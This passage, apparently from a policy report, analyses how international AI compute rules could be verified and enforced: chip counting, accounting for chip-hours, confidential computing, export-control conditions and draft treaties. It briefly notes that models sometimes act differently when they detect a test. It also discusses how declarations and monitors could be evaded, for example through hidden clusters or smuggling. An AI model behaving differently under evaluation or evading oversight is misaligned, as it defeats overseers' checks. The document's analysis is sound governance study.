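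State records, however, already listed 69 turbines, only 14 of which had pollution controls by late July. The permit was for 41 permanent turbines with these controls, but delays in building them had left the company dependent on temporary ones. The satellite showed how much pollution this caused, which the records did not, but it could not have detected emissions at the permitted level.

This method would also be a very poor way to count chips. Even if pollution corresponded perfectly to the number of chips in use, the estimate's error of about 19 per cent would amount to 146,000 of the site's 770,000 chips. Satellites can confirm that a huge site exists and is running, but someone still has to count the chips on site.

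### What the chips were doing

The same chip can train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. To check a declared training run, inspectors could pick pieces of it at random and repeat them on computers they trust. If 5 per cent of the pieces were false, a sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The repeated results may match the originals only approximately. Baker and colleagues also warn that inspectors would need further tests to catch declarations designed to pass this check.

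Re-running the work can confirm that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Baker and colleagues would therefore also account for the chips' time:

Chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

The share of peak is hard to know, since it can range from under 1 per cent to about 90 per cent depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. Suppose a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations on the chips in the earlier example. At 40 per cent of peak, the run takes 6.9 million chip-hours. An inspector who thinks a competent team should have achieved 50 per cent will accept that the run needed only 5.6 million. At that rate, the remaining 1.4 million chip-hours could perform another 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the EU threshold.

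The company may have written slow software. But the disputed time is 20 per cent of the total, compared with a 1.8 per cent gap in the chip count. Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the disputed share by comparing the chips' measured power use with what the declared work should need. The most precise version might require making and installing millions of sensors, one for every chip.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors would need to see the data only if they asked for an explanation.

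Purpose is harder to verify than quantity. Avellar and Grunewald give a low rating to checking a customer's stated use against its line of business. The check might expose a small trading company that orders 10,000 chips, but a cloud provider can plausibly claim almost any use.

Scher and Thiergart prefer to limit what the chips can do. Groups of chips must exchange much more data to train a large model than to answer questions with it. A data centre could give each group of 128 chips fast internal connections and only a slow link to the outside. Inspectors would then have to check the cables instead of judging the owner's intentions. The slow links could stop a large training run, but they would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which involved agents running on a model that OpenAI had already trained.

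Staff are the best source available now for checking declarations. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology and can test any part of a declaration, much as defectors revealed what the Soviet Union had left out of its biological weapons forms. Baker and colleagues note that Meta credited 529 contributors to Llama 3 and Google credited 1,254 to Gemini. Such contributors are possible witnesses, but there may be fewer of them as AI does more of the work.

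### A threshold that gets easier to stay under

A fixed compute threshold is convenient because companies can tell in advance whether they will cross it. But there is little agreement on where to set it. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ total operations. The choice of threshold determines how much the 2,000 missing chips matter.

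| Threshold (operations) | Time for 2,000 chips to reach it |
|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 14 days |
| 10²⁵ | 145 days |
| 10²⁶ | 4 years |
| 10²⁷ | 40 years |

Better algorithms make any such number out of date. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train would take 1.25 × 10²⁴. The missing chips could train it in 18 days, and under a 10²⁵ rule nobody would have to declare it. Chemical weapons limits do not have this problem, because the lethal dose of sarin stays the same.

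Regulators can lower the threshold, but then they have to inspect more companies and smaller sites. They could also add tests of what a model can do, though models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test. Scher and Thiergart treat the size of a training run as a rough proxy for danger, and expect that rules may eventually have to cover later training and everyday use too.

Baker and colleagues doubt that any regime can keep a given ability out of reach indefinitely. They would use verification to watch the most capable models and give governments time to prepare defences before others catch up. Limits on chip production could extend that time, at a high cost. Gaining time seems a realistic aim, but a declaration system would have to keep changing its threshold, which is difficult for a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

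### Protecting secrets

A list of a company's chips would be of limited use to a competitor, but a full declaration of how the company used them would include its model weights and code, which are among its most valuable assets. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) consider this conflict between openness and security the central political problem for some AI agreements.

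One remedy is *confidential computing*, a chip feature that runs only a program both sides have approved and releases only the result. An inspector could learn whether a model passed a test without seeing the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic. But the technology is not yet secure enough to protect secrets from a hostile state. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024.

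Harack and colleagues also propose a special data centre that both sides have inspected and can monitor. Companies could send it sensitive files, and it would release only a little information, perhaps just a yes or no. It would work alongside simple monitoring devices in ordinary data centres. States would have to build all of this first.

A country with only a few data centres and weak defences might fear, as Iran does with its nuclear sites, that declaring where they are would invite an attack. Baker and colleagues regard locations as less sensitive than models, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. But each could retaliate if the other attacked.

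Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious work. The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found that funders granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on one promising family of monitoring devices, and expected to provide another $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for similar hardware. The upper estimate for 2025 would buy about 330 H100 chips at $30,000 each.

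## Proposals to tie chips and market access to disclosure

Inspectors could check a declared stock of AI chips fairly well, but someone has to declare it first. Researchers have designed three international schemes under which a country that refused to take part would lose access to foreign markets or AI chips. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose that countries stop importing AI products from places that fail to regulate their developers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, would deny such places the newest chips. The draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let only its members run AI chips in significant numbers, and only under supervision.

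| Design | Seat | Who can withhold it | What triggers a declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Selling AI products to certified countries and buying chips from them | Each certified country, under its own trade laws | Models above about 10²⁴ operations, data centres above about 1,000 chips |
| Belfield | Buying the newest AI chips in bulk | The few countries that make the chips and chipmaking machines | Training runs above 10²⁶ operations |
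| Draft treaty | Making, buying and running AI chips | The members, led by the United States and China | Training runs above 10²² operations, clusters above 16 H100s |

### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether a country had written the agreed standards into law and could enforce them. They would model the assessment on FATF's 11 outcome ratings, so the scheme might well end up, like FATF, with countries that have good laws but weak results.

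Companies would report to their own governments. A developer would describe a planned model, including its training data, its training methods and the hardware it would run on. A large data centre would account for every AI chip it bought, and report customers who trained frontier models or used them for high-risk purposes. Each government would then report to the international organization on its regulation. Military AI would be exempt from these requirements.

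Sanctions usually fail because each government hopes another will bear the burden of imposing them. In the stronger version of this design, a country must write the trade bans into its own law to be certified. The bans then apply by default, and a government that wants to spare an ally has to change the law and risk its own certificate. Aviation already works partly this way. China's civil aviation law, for example, recognises foreign airworthiness certificates only if the requirements behind them meet the international minimum. Trager and colleagues admit that the arrangement could break down if a large market left.

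The import ban would be much harder to apply to AI than to aircraft. It would cover goods whose supply chains used AI from an uncertified country, but a customs officer can't tell by inspecting a gearbox whether such AI helped to design it. The importer would have to declare which models its suppliers had used, and hardly anyone could check that declaration. A ban on exporting chips is more practical because chips are physical goods made in a handful of factories.

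### Chips in return for oversight

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would set safeguards and monitor whether countries kept them. A Secure Chips Agreement would ban bulk exports of the newest chips to countries that did not, much as nuclear suppliers require buyers to accept IAEA safeguards. Within each country, companies would notify the government before a frontier training run, assess the run's risks and report how they used their data centres. The agency would begin by checking published documents and might later audit data centres.

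Chip exporters could enforce a disclosure condition more easily than nuclear suppliers can. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on only one to three companies, nearly all of them in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan or South Korea. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so a developer cannot stay at the frontier by stockpiling them. India kept its reactors going through three decades of restricted supply, but an AI company cut off from new chips would fall behind much sooner.

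A country could regain access by complying. Belfield uses this to answer the charge that the agreement would antagonise China, since China could regain access to the chips that export controls deny it. He still expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, Chinese anger about the chip controls and American fear of espionage. The plan also assumes that better models will keep needing more compute, and he accepts that the case for it would be much weaker if they didn't.

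### The superintelligence treaty

The draft treaty comes from researchers at MIRI, who want to stop the development of AI far more capable than people until someone can show it is safe. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a limit some models had already exceeded when they wrote it. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring.

This design requires the most detailed declarations of the three. Members must keep every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility. Within 120 days they submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and they update it at least every 90 days. They give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have certified its destruction, so a member could not explain missing chips by claiming unrecorded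 breakages.

Such a register would be hard to check for completeness. According to the proposal, inspectors would probably find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. It describes detection of sites with 1,000 as uncertain, and clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find, although the duty to declare starts at 16. One hidden 16-chip cluster would matter little, since by the proposal's calculation it would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Hundreds of them would matter more, particularly if a government were hiding them.

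Members could normally buy chips from one another, while exporters would normally refuse to sell to anyone else. At first, the United States and China would be the only members of the treaty's executive council. The council would act by consensus, and either country could veto the technical staff's decisions, so neither could be outvoted if it broke the rules. The Soviet Union escaped Security Council scrutiny of its biological weapons in the same way. The draft relies on the two countries watching each other with their own intelligence services as well as through inspectors.

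### Chip exports now

The United States already attaches conditions to its chips, but they depend mainly on who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule in force since 19 November, aims to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad that they cannot freely buy. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that provides "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or other places under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

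*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has 15,824 units, so the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, these would take a little over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

The rule also requires a licence for exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk that someone will divert them. Buyers with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. This is a true disclosure condition, but only American companies benefit from it. A Malaysian company would still need a licence, even if it offered to report the same information.

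The bureau also threatens import restrictions and tighter chip controls against countries that tolerate evasion. As in Trager and colleagues' design, a whole country could lose trade because of weak enforcement, but the United States would judge how well the country stops smuggling rather than how well it regulates AI developers.

An earlier federal plan did apply to developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations, their security measures, their test results and their large computing clusters. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made reporting quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was finalized. Belfield had counted these duties among the first steps towards his agency.

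The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued the same month, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. Data centre operators could have qualified for easier access by meeting security and reporting standards. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026.

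China has also begun to set conditions. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and does not cover access through websites or apps. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). They register with the Chinese government, so other countries would learn nothing from the process. China would also have little to withhold under the controls, because anyone can already download many of its best models.

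### Who has signed what

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for tighter control of frontier models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, lists their demands:

- Companies should have to test models before release and give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
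- UN members should consider a new body to set standards, verify compliance and bring governments together when AI crosses agreed thresholds.

Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore and the Netherlands were among the signatories. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not.

Britain, France, Japan, six other countries and nine companies signed Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) in Paris on 9 November. In it, developers promise to "disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks" and to be able to shut down models under their control. They promise to support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also see value in better incident reporting and will explore whether a way of cooperating on it "would help". Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI signed, but Google,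 Meta, SpaceX and the American and Chinese governments did not. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises.

Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He cannot withhold chips or market access from countries that refuse, and the United States and China can each veto action by the Security Council.

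Signing has not brought better access to chips either. Singapore backed the September call, and two months later the United States introduced a licence requirement for five countries, including Singapore.

### When the country that must disclose controls the chips

Tax havens tightened their laws because they depended on foreign business. The United States has the most AI to disclose and depends on other countries much less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing clusters by performance, and China about 15 per cent. American companies also design most of the chips. In the filing model, the loss L that other countries could impose on the United States by withholding chips is close to zero.

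China could lose more, but American controls already restrict its supply of chips, so a threat to restrict it would add little pressure. Despite those controls, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that it claimed could rival the leading American models at a fraction of the cost.

Other countries have more leverage as customers. American developers want to sell in Europe, Canada and Australia, and governments there could refuse to admit a model that nobody outside the company had tested. Refusing would also hurt local businesses that use the model, and the United States could retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

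ASML's chip-printing machines give the Netherlands stronger leverage. Using it against the United States would be a drastic step for a military ally, and Washington could retaliate by withholding the American parts that the machines contain.

The United States and China might still disclose to each other, because each wants to know what the other is doing. The benefit of taking part would then be the rival's declarations, and either side could withhold its own without anyone else's help. In the filing model, with the same costs as before (c = 30 and k = 2) and a one in two chance of detecting a false filing, honest disclosure is the better choice if the rival's declarations are worth more than 56. If the chance is one in 20, they have to be worth more than 560, so reciprocal disclosure would still need inspection.

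The history of Cold War arms control suggests that rivals can come to accept more disclosure over time. Soviet leaders long objected to inspections on their territory, so the first nuclear arms agreements of the 1970s relied on satellites and other methods that each side could use alone. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles then allowed inspections of former production sites for 13 years, and under the START treaty of 1991 the two sides shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. But these disclosures concerned missiles that had already been built, while a frontier developer would be revealing methods that a rival could copy within months.

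A government that fears a rival's programme has more to gain from the rival's declarations, but it may also be keener to protect its own secrets. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the government fears. If it mainly fears that its rival will get ahead, it has good reason to hide its own lead. If it fears that either side could lose control of a model, it gains more when both disclose. The draft treaty's drafters want governments to fear loss of control, but they expect each government to assume that the other is hiding chips, and warn that this could undermine the whole agreement.

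A smaller group of countries could start without the two largest powers. Trager and colleagues suggest this if a broad agreement takes too long. FATF grew from a G7 project into a system covering more than 200 jurisdictions, but its founders controlled banks that everyone else needed. Of the nine countries that signed in Paris, only the Netherlands and Japan have comparable control over the chip supply. The first members would also tend to be countries with little to hide, like those that had lifted their payment restrictions before accepting the IMF's Article VIII.

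Whether a small club is worth having depends on its purpose. The paper proposing the draft treaty estimates that if the United States alone stopped advancing, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a ban needs both countries. A club that only shares test results and incident reports could be useful without either country, especially if American companies take part, as four did in Paris.

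### Secrets, burdens and missing capacity

Because an international regulator might leak what it learns, or its members might use it to spy, Trager and colleagues would leave each government to inspect its own companies. Setting the standards could still reveal secrets. If an American company found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the compute, the threshold for declaring a model should fall from 10²⁴ operations to 10²³, but every rival would learn from a request to lower it that such a method existed. A government could recommend the new threshold without giving its reasons, though others would then have less reason to accept it. The IAEA has had a similar problem with intelligence from its members, which it limits by restricting the material to a few staff, sometimes only the director general and a small circle.

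Keeping foreign inspectors out protects secrets but weakens verification. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, compared its inspections to a lift company's, and pointed out that a sign saying the building's owner had checked the lift might be less credible. Trager and colleagues use his remark to explain why a small country might invite the international organization to inspect its companies. The remark applies even more to the United States and China, which would inspect their own. Countries with few AI developers could therefore face stricter checks than countries with the most advanced ones, much as countries without nuclear weapons already face stricter checks than the nuclear powers under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

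Belfield concedes that his agreement would draw the same complaint of unfairness. He expects large chip buyers without strong AI regulation, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to resent it. Those countries could afford to build a regulator, but many others have no AI chips to regulate. Gomes cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, with the processors used for AI on offer in 30 of them.

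Some countries have almost nothing to declare, so leaving them out would do the regime little harm at first. But if certification were also a condition for selling products made with AI, their exporters could lose business because their governments lacked a few dozen specialists. Trager and colleagues would have an international organization inspect companies for governments that asked, and help those governments build their own regulators. There is a precedent in aviation, where Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States sent experts to help Kyrgyzstan after a poor safety audit in 2016. The draft treaty would let non-members rent computing power from monitored data centres in member countries, although this access might be ended if necessary.

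Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions without a supervised alternative push AI use out of sight. His best evidence is a smuggling network that American prosecutors broke up in 2025, after it had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips, enough to reach 10²⁵ operations in under two months. The case shows that people will evade an outright ban, but it is weaker evidence about a rule that lets buyers qualify by disclosing, because an honest buyer would then have a legal way to get the chips.

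A country with cheap electricity and no AI rules could still become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", attracting developers who want to avoid disclosure rules elsewhere. Gomes suggests giving countries without their own chips subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. The richer members would have to pay for this, but a country that became a haven could then lose its access.
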